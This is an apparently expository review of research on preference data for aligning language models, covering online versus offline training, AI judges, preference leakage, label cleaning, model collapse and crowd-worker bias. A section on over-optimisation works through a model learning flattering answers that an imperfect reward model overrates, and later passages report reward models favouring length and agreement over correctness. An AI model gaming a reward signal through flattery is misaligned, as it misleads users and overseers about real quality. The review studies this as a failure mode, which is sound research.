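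Fresher data helped when the starting model rarely gave the preferred responses. When the shortest response was preferred, sampling more often produced shorter responses after fewer updates. The advantage grew when the researchers replaced 95% of the preference data with shortened responses unlike the starting model's. But fresher data made little difference when the preferred length was the dataset's average, which the model already produced often. The researchers found the benefit again when a reward model, standing in for people, supplied more realistic preferences.

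These results fit the coverage theory in one respect, because a model that needs to change very little can't end up far from its data. But online methods did not always beat offline ones. In the shortest-response task, DPO on stored data reached an average length of 1.0, while PPO only got down to 20.5 even though it used fresh samples. DPO on fresh samples also reached 1.0, and took 0.4 hours instead of 1.3. Fresh samples clearly improved DPO's final result only with the shortened data, where the average length fell from 11.8 to zero.

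Some reuse of old samples did no harm, as PPO performed about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, probably because it ignores samples that differ too much from what the current model would write. The practical gap between the approaches was also modest when Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with DPO.

### New responses, old judgements

In all of Tajwar and colleagues' online experiments with language models, new responses were scored by a reward model that had learned from the same stored preferences the offline methods used. They call the benefit surprising for this reason. A likely explanation is that a judgement can apply to responses other than the one that prompted it. For example, a reward model can learn from pairs of long answers that people prefer the shorter one. The language model then tries somewhat shorter answers, gets higher scores for them, and repeats this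 until it writes answers shorter than any in the data.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey, separate two questions that researchers often merge. One is whose responses the model learns from, its own or someone else's. The other is whether training works from a fixed dataset or keeps gathering new data. For feedback data, it also helps to ask separately about the judgements:

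| Responses | Judgements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | Stored | DPO on HH-RLHF |
| New | A reward model trained on stored labels | PPO in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments |
| New | New labels from people | The last part of HH-RLHF, when its makers collected it |
| Stored | New labels from people | Yeh and colleagues' re-examination of HH-RLHF |

Scoring new responses with an old reward model can also lead to over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning favours high-scoring responses, including those that the reward model overrates. Past a certain point, the measured reward keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls.

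Suppose that a reference model nearly always gives ordinary answers, which both people and the reward model score at 2. Once in 10,000 responses, it gives an answer stuffed with flattery. People would score that answer at 0, but the reward model has never met anything like it and gives it 10. The exact solution of the penalised objective then gives these results:

| $\beta$ | Share of flattering answers | Average score from the reward model | Average score from people |
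|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 23% | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

A developer who watched only the reward model's average score would choose the last row. A stronger KL penalty prevents this, but it also limits the model's improvement where the reward model is right. Clipping scores at a maximum of 4 also helps, bringing the share of flattering answers at $\beta = 0.5$ back down to 0.5%. Clipping enforces Song and colleagues' assumption that rewards have a limit.

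Training finds the reward model's mistake by sampling new responses, but it takes new judgements to correct it. Once a quarter of the answers are flattering, annotators who compare recent samples will soon see some and mark them down, and the next reward model will learn from those judgements. Bai and colleagues found with their two reward models that such mistakes matter in practice. In Tajwar and colleagues' artificial tasks, length is easy for a reward model to learn, and they did not test how the reward model's quality affects the benefit of fresh samples.

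### When fixed or mixed data does as well

If a model never writes a certain kind of proof, sampling from it more often will not produce one to reward. Zhao and colleagues point out that responses from other sources can expose a model to behaviour it would not yet reliably produce by itself. A stored answer from an expert or a stronger model can therefore teach something that fresh samples would miss, which is one reason developers combine stored data with fresh samples.

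Some faults that seem to come from fixed data actually come from the loss function. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, consider a reference model that is already ideal for some prompts and poor for others. Ideally, training would improve the model's answers to the second group without making its answers to the first worse. They prove that, under mild assumptions, no loss in a broad family that includes DPO can do this.

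For example, suppose a model gives two responses with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, people prefer the first 75% of the time, and the ideal is to match their preferences. DPO still shifts the model toward the first response, even though it already matches those preferences. With $\beta = 1$, DPO multiplies the ratio of the probabilities, which is 3, by another 3, so they become 0.9 and 0.1. Reinforcement learning with the same KL penalty has the same optimal solution, so fresh responses would not prevent the error. Hu and colleagues propose different losses that leave a good reference model unchanged, and report that these beat DPO and its relatives on real preference data. They acknowledge the evidence in favour of online training but argue that offline methods still deserve study.

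A few well-chosen new comparisons may also help more than many random ones. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, study fixed data from users with different preferences. They describe each user's preferences with $d$ numbers, which might measure how much the user cares about qualities such as brevity or tone. If the responses in the stored pairs differ in length but hardly ever in tone, adding thousands of similar pairs will reveal almost nothing about tone, and the error will depend mostly on how poorly the data covers it.

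Liu and colleagues' method starts from the stored data and pools the user's comparisons with those of people who seem to have similar preferences. Pooling more people makes the estimates less noisy but risks including people whose preferences differ from the user's. The method then asks the user for new comparisons where the data is weakest. Liu and colleagues prove that when the stored data is very unbalanced, one such comparison can be worth as much as $d$ stored ones.

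In simulations that began with 20% of the stored data and ran for 500 further rounds, this mixture beat an online-only method by about 88% and a version that added new comparisons at random by about 58%. New data therefore helped more when the comparisons were selected deliberately. But Liu and colleagues used a simplified mathematical model of preferences, so these percentages may not carry over to a language model whose weak spots nobody can list in advance.

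### Which responses people compare

A dataset's responses also affect what its judgements appear to mean. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study a relative of DPO called identity preference optimization, or IPO. It rewards a response for its average chance of beating the responses in the dataset:

$$\pi^*(i) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}\Big)$$

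Here $P_{ij}$ is the chance that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and $\mu_j$ is how often response $j$ appears in the data. The winning response may change if the mix of responses it is compared with changes, even if people's preferences stay the same.

For example, suppose that people prefer answer A to B 70% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, so A beats both of the others. If all three appear equally often, A has the highest average win rate, 0.60, compared with 0.57 for B. But if 80% of the responses are C, A still averages 0.60 while B rises to 0.80. A dataset full of weak answers like C therefore favours B, because B beats C more often than A does, even though people usually prefer A to B.

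Chen and colleagues prove that no single way of sampling makes IPO rank the most preferred response first for every possible set of preferences. They also prove that the sampling method doesn't disrupt the order of responses when preferences are strongly transitive. This means that if people prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they prefer X to Z at least as strongly as they prefer X to Y or Y to Z. The Bradley-Terry model has this property, but the example above does not, because A beats B more often than it beats C.

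Chen and colleagues then examine repeating the process, with each new model supplying responses for the next round of comparisons. The outcome depends on $\beta$, on the share $\lambda$ of responses that come from the current model instead of a fixed source, and on $\alpha$, which sets how far the developer replaces the original reference model with the current one. The analysis assumes that the preferences $P$ are known exactly, so any failure comes from the procedure rather than from poor labels.

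If preferences run in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, the model can chase them forever. With three answers, each preferred to the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, the balanced policy becomes unstable when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

Suppose each preference in the circle is 75%, so $a = 0.25$, and the reference model is fixed, so $\alpha = 0$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and only fresh responses, the left side is about 2.1 and the model keeps switching from one answer to the next. Taking half the responses from a fixed source lowers the left side to about 0.5, so in this example mixing in old data makes training more stable.

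Strongly transitive preferences cause a different problem, because each round moves more probability to the favourite response. If the developer always replaces the reference model with the latest one, the policy eventually gives the favourite every time. Keeping part of the original reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still come very close to it. Adding varied fixed data does not remove the tendency. Collapse may not matter for a question with one right answer, but every user who asked for a story would get the same one, even if only a slight majority liked it best.

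To test this, Chen and colleagues built preferences from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored responses on several qualities. They simulated up to 3,000 rounds on 118 circular and 4,924 strongly transitive sets of four responses. The simulations updated the probabilities of the responses in each set and did not train a language model. Larger values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda/\beta$ made these probabilities swing more strongly in the circular sets and concentrate more in the others. The count of 118 is not an estimate of how often people's real preferences are circular, because the researchers picked a quality at random for each comparison, which creates circular preferences.

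### Does preference data age?

Preference data can become outdated in its prompts, its responses or the tastes it records. The evidence so far is mainly about responses, and even that evidence is indirect. The "stale" responses in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments came from the same model a few updates earlier, which is very different from using responses a weaker model wrote years ago.

In the HyPO results, Llama 3 scored lower on MT-Bench after DPO on UltraFeedback and fell from 74.9% to 73.6% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Old, weak responses could explain the decline, since Llama 3 came out in 2024 and UltraFeedback's responses came from models of 2023 or earlier. But the same model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose, and HyPO avoided nearly all of the MT-Bench loss with the same stored pairs. The MT-Bench loss therefore seems to be due more to how far DPO let the model drift than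 to the age of the data.

The example with answers A, B and C suggests a more specific way feedback data can become outdated. When most responses are poor, it makes sense to prefer answers that reliably beat them. As models improve, the choice is increasingly between good answers, and the old comparisons are little help in predicting which one people would choose. How much this affects real datasets depends on how far people's choices depart from the Bradley-Terry model.

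Readers who once liked long, formatted answers might tire of them after seeing thousands. None of these experiments could detect such a change in taste, because each one held the judge constant. GPT-4 judged the summaries, Tajwar and colleagues used a fixed rule or reward model as the true reward, and Chen and colleagues kept the same table of preferences in every round.

A fixed dataset also helps researchers compare methods. Song and colleagues could compare DPO with HyPO fairly because both methods used the same pairs. If the judgements had changed between runs, that change might have caused some of the difference in results. However, researchers usually cannot go back to the original annotators to ask what they think of a newer response, or whether they would still make the same choice.

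### Topics and values that a dataset leaves out

Mathematical coverage does not measure whether a dataset is missing topics. Both of Song and colleagues' definitions include every possible response, but only to prompts in the training distribution. A dataset with no questions about farming could meet the strictest condition and still teach a model nothing about what farmers want from an answer. The definitions also assume a single hidden reward, so they do not account for whose judgements are missing.

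Liu and colleagues come closer, because they allow users to differ and look for the preferences that the data reveals least about. But their method needs a list of features on which responses can differ. It can detect that a dataset has too few comparisons about tone only if someone has put tone on the list.

Disclosures about public datasets give reason for concern that their feedback reflects too narrow a range of values. A few contributors supplied much of OpenAssistant and of the early HH-RLHF data, and a single model scored all of UltraFeedback. These judges are unlikely to represent everyone who uses a chatbot. However, knowing who judged does not show which values are missing, because a group of any size may disagree widely or share a blind spot.

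An audit would need to compare the dataset with something outside it. A sample of real requests, sorted by subject, could show which topics users often raise but annotators rarely saw. To check values, an auditor could ask people of different ages, countries and beliefs to judge a sample of the stored pairs, then look for groups that consistently disagree with the original labels. The experiments in this section made no such comparison. They don't show how large the gaps are, or whether a model trained on the data inherits them or fills them with what it learned in pretraining.

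## What changes when a model supplies the feedback?

A model can write the responses in a preference pair, pick the winner, or do both. If it writes the responses, a student model trained on them can learn its facts, mistakes and style. If it only picks the winner, it influences the student only through the responses it favours. A dataset can therefore combine good responses with bad labels or the reverse, and a developer who replaces the wrong part will see little improvement.

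### How a model judges a pair

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) showed a model from Google's PaLM 2 family a text and two responses, numbered 1 and 2. They asked it to explain which was better, added the explanation to the prompt and then asked for a choice. As the label, they used the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens "1" and "2", rescaled to add up to one. A label of 0.6 to 0.4 records that the choice was close, which the chosen number alone would not show. They estimated that labelling this way cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

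The order in which a model judge sees two responses can change which one it prefers. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first, but only 0.3 when B comes first. Lee and colleagues asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the two results. In this example the average is 0.55, so A barely wins. They found that this bias was strongest in small models.

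Averaging a judge's labels over both orders of the answers cannot remove a bias towards longer answers, because that bias is the same in both orders. People share this fault with model judges. The models that Lee and colleagues trained wrote longer responses than before, whether the labels came from a judge or from humans, and both kinds of model kept their advantage after a correction for length. With a different set of human preferences, neither kind of label brought a meaningful improvement after that correction.

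Favouring machine-written text is more specific to models. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested existing reward models on pairs of stories and found that they did significantly worse when a person had written the better story and a model the worse one than when models had written both. Training against such a reward model could push a language model away from the stories that readers like best. A reward model whose training data included preferred human-written stories did better on the mixed pairs, which suggests that the usual training data is at least part of the cause, though the human stories might also have been harder to judge for some other reason.

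### When the judge is related to the student

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the model that judges a student model also wrote the student's training data. They gave 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and trained a separate copy of the student on each one's responses. The same three models then acted as judges, comparing the students two at a time.

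The preference leakage score measures how much each judge favors its own student. Suppose a student wins 60% of its comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the rival's teacher judges. Its own teacher's figure is a fifth higher than the 50% average, so the excess is 20%. The score is the mean of the two students' excesses.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with a larger student. Every high score involves Gemini, and GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences. The score uses no human judgments, so it can show that two judges lean in opposite directions but not which one is wrong.

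Li and colleagues then varied the link between the judge and the training data, using the GPT-4o and Gemini students:

| Link between the judge and the student's training | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the responses | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's responses wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series wrote them | 2.8% |
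| The judge only labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is the best evidence that synthetic responses and synthetic labels have different effects. In that test, the student first learned from answers written by people, and GPT-4o or Gemini then chose between two sampled responses at a time. Training on these choices passed on much less of the two models' taste than training on their written answers did. The second row shows that the taste can also survive an extra generation of copying.

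Much of what students inherit is style. A small classifier was 82% accurate at identifying which of the three models had taught a student, although the judges recognised their own students no better than chance. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Mathematics questions produced the least leakage, and open-ended questions such as writing tasks produced more.

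Leakage limits research more directly than it limits models. It may not make a student worse, but a researcher who relies on a related judge will overrate the student. GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback and also judges AlpacaEval, so an AlpacaEval gain after training on UltraFeedback may be partly due to leakage. The effect looks small in public rankings. Vicuna, a student of GPT-4, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, where people vote. Changing the judge's prompt did not reduce the bias, but adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples cut one measure of the bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

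### Do human labels train better models?

Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by having people evaluate the finished models. They trained one small PaLM 2 model on human labels and another on labels from a larger PaLM 2 model. Evaluators preferred the human-label model's summaries to the starting model's 73% of the time, and the AI-label model's 71% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%. Neither difference between human and AI labels was statistically significant. On prompts that might draw out harmful answers, 88% of responses were harmless after training on AI labels and 76% after training on human labels, up from 64% at the start.

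When a judge of the student's own size labelled the summaries, evaluators still preferred the trained model 68% of the time, so the improvement did not require a larger judge to pass on its ability. In another version, the judge scored each new response from 1 to 10 during training, without a reward model. On helpful dialogue, the judge was an exact copy of the student's starting point, and evaluators preferred the trained model 66% of the time. So a model can sometimes recognise a better answer than it usually writes.

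These are old, small models. The human labels also came from existing datasets, including HH-RLHF, whose crowd labels are inconsistent, so matching them is a modest achievement. Combining human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone, although Lee and colleagues thought other ways of combining them might work.

Newer results also favour model labels in some settings. Yeh and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Tao and Li, in which feedback from a weak language model trained to provide it matched or beat fully human-annotated data. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong judges that reason before answering handle unfamiliar responses better than reward models trained on human preferences. The judges are too expensive to run on every pair, so Xu and colleagues send them only the pairs where the reward model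 is uncertain. This worked significantly better than sending the same number of pairs at random. However, the judges differ from the reward models in more than the source of their labels, so their better handling of unfamiliar responses doesn't show that human labels are worse.

### Forty million pairs, raw and checked

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested both sources of labels on a much larger scale. They began with evidence that open reward models had stopped improving. Scores on RewardBench, the standard test, had risen from about 80 to over 90, but results on newer tests had not consistently improved. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. Liu and colleagues suspected that the preference datasets were too narrow, labelled by models, or poorly checked.

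Nearly 40 reward models were each trained on a different public dataset, and the best averaged 69.4 across seven tests. A reward model trained on all the datasets together averaged 68.9, so adding more of the same kind of data did not help.

Whether human or model labels look better can depend on whose judgements the test contains. One reward model was trained on about 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. It averaged 61.7, while one trained on GPT-4's judgements in a version of UltraFeedback averaged 68.8. But on the one test made of Arena votes, the Arena-trained model scored 69.4 and the other 64.4.

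Liu and colleagues then gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and checked them in two stages. The first stage covered up to about a million pairs over eight rounds. Language models noted each pair's subject, how objective or controversial the choice was, and what a good answer needed. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, later joined by some of the researchers, checked part of the data to produce "gold" labels, and models produced "silver" labels for the rest.

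In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. They then added eight similar unchecked pairs for each mistake and $8(1-p)$, rounded up, for each correct prediction made with probability $p$, so a correct prediction at 0.9 added only one. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar gold examples in their prompts, and the team combined their answers.

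In the second stage, two reward models checked the remaining pairs without human labour: the best one from the first stage, and another trained only on human-checked labels. A pair could skip further labelling if its original label agreed with the second reward model and with either the first one or the language models. The whole process left 26 million pairs. People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels this filter kept and with 92% of its decisions to reverse a label.

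The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on the seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. Adding pairs from the discarded 14 million, with their labels reversed, raised the average to 88.6. *Clean First, Align Later* also describes versions of its cleaning methods that reverse suspect labels instead of deleting the pairs.

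Models or automatic checks produced most of the labels in these tests, so Liu and colleagues also measured how often their 8-billion-parameter reward model agreed with human judgements on held-out pairs. It agreed 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. A Llama model trained with it through reinforcement learning averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 when trained with the better of two older reward models.

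To find out what the human work contributed, they repeated the first stage without it, using an earlier collection of 16 million pairs:

| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked pairs | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by models alone, with some labels reversed | 70.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
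| Filtered with human guidance, with some labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

The table gives the average scores of the resulting reward models. Human guidance raised the average by about five points by the eighth round, or by more than eight with reversed labels. Adding 12 million more unchecked pairs produced a reward model that scored no higher than the one trained on the small starting set. The advantage of human guidance may be larger than this, because the filter without it used each round's reward model, which appears to have come from the main, human-guided process.

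In a separate experiment, though, most of the gain from human guidance came from letting annotators use search engines and language models. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4, which may be chance, because the groups of pairs being compared already differed by up to 0.6 points. Giving them the models' descriptions and guidelines raised it to 72.1, and letting them use search engines and language models as well raised it to 74.2. Filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 in a similar test.

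Another comparison supports the same conclusion. On questions with fairly objective answers, language models alone matched 75% of the gold labels, and people without language models matched 81%. On subjective questions, the models matched 63% and the people 76%. Language models that saw similar gold examples matched 93% on the fairly objective questions and 84% on the subjective ones. This comparison favours combined methods because the annotators who produced the gold labels had used language models.

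The results suggest that poor labels held these reward models back more than synthetic text did. Over 99% of the 40 million pairs contain model-written prompts or responses, yet a reward model trained on them beat every open rival. But the experiments don't show how a stronger judge would do. When Liu and colleagues combined all their labelling models into one judge, it averaged 86.0, beating their best reward model on two tests of correctness and losing on the other five. They could not afford to run fully automatic checking at scale with the latest reasoning models of the time, and current models are stronger.

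### How two weak answers can teach a stronger model

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that the difference in quality between two responses (the "delta") can teach a model even if it already writes better answers than both. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model of about the same ability as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the preferred responses that remained lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same responses, paired with worse ones, raised it to 64.5.

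An artificial task shows this most clearly. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model used an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but training it to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, because the model learned to use more headings rather than to use three. Training it to prefer two headings to three lowered the average to 1.1, and training it on pairs with equal numbers of headings had little effect.

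Geng and colleagues analysed the same effect in a simple classifier, which can be pictured as an arrow. The correct classifier is another arrow, and a classifier gets more answers right the smaller the angle between the two. At 0° it is always right, and at 90° it is guessing. Suppose that a student and two teachers all err to the same side, and each arrow has length one. Imitating the better teacher adds part of that teacher's arrow to the student's. Learning to prefer the better teacher's answers to the weaker teacher's adds part of the difference between their arrows. The results below use a half in both cases:

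| Classifier | Angle from the correct arrow | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Better teacher | 60° | 67% |
| Weaker teacher | 84° | 53% |
| Student before training | 37° | 80% |
| Student after imitating the better teacher | 45° | 75% |
| Student after learning the difference | 28° | 84% |

A student that imitates the better teacher copies its errors along with its knowledge. Subtracting the weaker teacher removes most of the errors the two teachers share and leaves mainly what the better teacher gets right more often. This helps the student even though it already beats both teachers.

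Geng and colleagues prove that, with enough dimensions and careful training, the student improves with high probability if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

Here $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines of the angles for the better teacher, the weaker teacher and the untrained student. The number $s$ measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's error. In the example, the left side is 0.14 and the right side is −0.06. If the better teacher shared more of the student's error than the weaker teacher did, $s$ would be positive and training could make the student worse. Unrelated errors rarely line up in many dimensions, so $s$ is usually small, but language models trained on similar text may share more errors than this assumes.

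The stronger model only needs to give better responses on average, since mistakes in individual pairs tend to cancel out. So Geng and colleagues could label responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as winners and those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one as losers, without using a judge to check which was better. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels.

They trained Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on the pairs, starting from the version before its preference training. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data instead, which used responses from much larger models and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o, gave 63.0. Relabelling the new pairs with GPT-4o gave 62.9, so a better judge did not help here.

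The small Qwen model scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice the student's 31.2, so some of the improvement may be ordinary learning from a better teacher. A pair of small Llama models provides a cleaner test because the better one averaged 55.5, below the student, and was slightly worse than the student at school mathematics. Training on this pair still raised the student's average to 61.1 and its school mathematics score from 76.0 to 81.5.

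Responses from a much weaker model brought a smaller gain, and wider gaps in quality stopped helping beyond a certain point. Training the student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made it worse. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO reduced the probability of responses better than any the student would write. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* emphasizes the quality of the chosen responses more, whereas in Geng and colleagues' experiments that quality mattered mainly until it reached the student's own level.

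These results count against the claim that a student can't outperform the models that supply its data. But the researchers relied on outside information, since they knew from benchmarks that the larger models were generally better. In a field where nobody knows which of two models gives better advice, the method has no reliable difference to train on. A difference also doesn't show when to stop, and the model that wrote 81 headings had made almost every word a heading.

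### Training on a model's own output, again and again

Model collapse is the gradual decline of a model trained repeatedly on its own output. Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to it in 2024. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), the decline happens mainly because each round loses some information about the real data.

Chance alone can do this. Suppose that 100 people recommend a drink, half of them tea and half coffee, and a model learns to give the two answers equally often. A developer samples 100 answers from it, trains the next model on those and repeats the process. The first sample might contain 54 recommendations of tea. The next model then learns to recommend tea 54% of the time, because its data doesn't include the original 50% figure. After 100 rounds, the share of tea typically differs from 50% by about 40 percentage points, and in many runs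 one of the drinks has disappeared. Rare answers disappear sooner. If 1% of people recommend cocoa, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and a model trained on that sample cannot bring it back.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse no longer occurred when developers added synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. Suppose the developer in the example keeps the 100 human answers and every later sample. Each new sample then makes up a smaller part of the total, so its errors have less effect. The share of tea typically stays within about 4 percentage points of 50%, however many rounds follow.

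After 99 rounds, the human answers are only 1% of the accumulated data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulation can avoid collapse but still include so much synthetic data that the final model is worse than one trained only on real data. It also describes adding only the newest model's output to the real data, which avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* describes another remedy, which is to add new real data in every round. None of these results gives a proportion of synthetic data that is safe for every model.

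These studies concern models that learn to reproduce a body of data, as in pretraining. Their findings don't transfer directly to preference training, which selects some responses over others instead of copying the previous model's output. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering of generated data, "as done in RLHF", for future work. Selection can protect a dataset because a good judge removes errors that would otherwise build up. Reward models trained on the Skywork data, nearly all of which includes synthetic text, improved once people and models had checked the labels. In Li and colleagues' experiments, leakage rose steadily with the share of synthetic responses and there was no clear safe level, so a mixture that prevents collapse could still bias an evaluation.

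Selection can also reduce variety faster than chance does, because a favourite response builds up in the way Chen and colleagues simulated. Suppose a judge prefers ornate stories to plain ones in 60% of mixed pairs, and each new model trains on the winners. Ornate stories then rise from half of the output to 89% after ten rounds. Larger samples would reduce random drift but not this effect. Using one judge for everything makes such a preference hard to notice.

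Human checking does not automatically restore the lost variety. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their detailed guidelines made annotators more consistent but may not fully capture minority preferences. The annotators also discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which response was better. Chalkidis worries that current alignment practice has a "flattening effect" on cultural differences. The experiments on synthetic labels mostly measured average accuracy or preference, so they would not have detected this flattening.

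## How do crowd workers' judgements differ from experts'?

Crowd workers may choose differently from experts because they make more careless mistakes, because the same features of an answer mislead most of them, or because they want something different from it. Careless mistakes matter least, since a developer can cancel them out by buying more labels. More labels don't correct a bias that most workers share, and a difference in preference may not be an error.

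### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that don't

Independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a majority vote. If five judges compare two answers and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

Now suppose that all the judges favour confident answers. In 80% of pairs the better answer is also the more confident one, and each judge picks it 80% of the time. In the other 20% the worse answer is more confident, and each judge is right only 30% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right only 79% of the time. Adding more judges raises that to at most 80%. A huge crowd would choose the more confident answer in every pair, so a reward model trained on its votes would have no evidence that anything else matters.

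Inter-rater agreement, which is how often annotators give the same judgement, doesn't reveal a shared bias towards confidence. Two unbiased judges agree on 58% of pairs, while two who favour confidence agree on 66%, so a developer who kept the crowd with the higher agreement would keep the biased one.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, give a simple formula for carelessness. A user compares a response from model A with one from model B, and picks A's with probability

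$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

where $p$ is the share of all people who would prefer A's response and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If 80% of people prefer A's response, a fully attentive user picks it 80% of the time, a user with $\eta = 0.5$ picks it 65% of the time, and one with $\eta = 0$ tosses a coin. Because $\eta$ is never negative, carelessness weakens a preference but cannot reverse it.

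Cai and Li find careless chatbot users, whose labels nobody can check individually, by showing them pairs of responses from models of different strength. If people in general prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, a user who picks it only half the time is probably guessing. The developer needs a separate estimate of that 70%, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be paying full attention when that model is only slightly better, or little attention when it is much better. To get this estimate, Cai and Li suggest asking engineers or language experts to judge a few dozen pairs.

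The filter can't always distinguish a user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers from one who is guessing. It also can't detect a bias that most people share, because $p$ is the share of people who prefer a response, so the majority's preference counts as correct.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, looked for a shared bias towards confidence. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowd workers on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, to mark errors in the answers. The researchers also marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

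The crowd workers missed some of the factual errors, and they missed more when an answer was assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the workers reported more. Complicated language didn't have the same effect on the workers' estimates.

Inattention is an unlikely explanation. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in a response that a model had written for a different prompt, and workers rated it below the other response over 97% of the time. But they also marked these responses as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer, which then affects how they judge each separate quality. If so, asking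 crowd workers about accuracy separately from overall quality won't fully solve the problem.

Another group of workers gave the responses an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness correlated with overall score at 0.68, although better answers may simply sound more assertive. Training on human preferences may also pass the bias on to models. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. The models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

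The experiment is three years old and used models such as Llama 2 and Falcon 40B. The researchers also admit that their own labels were not strictly unbiased. Later work supports the general finding that annotators undervalue accuracy. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* notes that reward models often give more weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user than to its correctness. It attributes this to annotators' limited knowledge, limited resources and biases.

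Findeis's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), describes annotation by both people and models as poor on long factual answers, mathematics and code. In his experiments, giving model judges tools such as web search and code execution often, but not always, improved their judgements. Annotators in the Skywork project also did better once they could use search engines and language models. Crowd workers may therefore differ from experts partly because they lack the time and tools to check answers. It is less clear how much a confident tone still misleads people, because newer models make fewer obvious mistakes and the remaining ones may be harder to spot in any tone.

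### Labels that reward models dispute

While Hosking and colleagues collected new judgements, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the existing crowd labels in HH-RLHF with the scores of eight leading reward models. For 7% of the pairs, none of the eight models scored the crowd worker's choice higher. For another 19%, between one and three did. Together, these pairs make up over a quarter of the dataset, including 39% of the harmlessness pairs and 21% of the helpfulness pairs.

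These figures measure disagreement between crowd workers and reward models, not the crowd's error rate. Developers trained reward models like these on datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4. If the eight models share a bias, they could all reject a sound human choice. The models also had to rank every pair, so in the harmlessness data they often had to choose between two bad answers.

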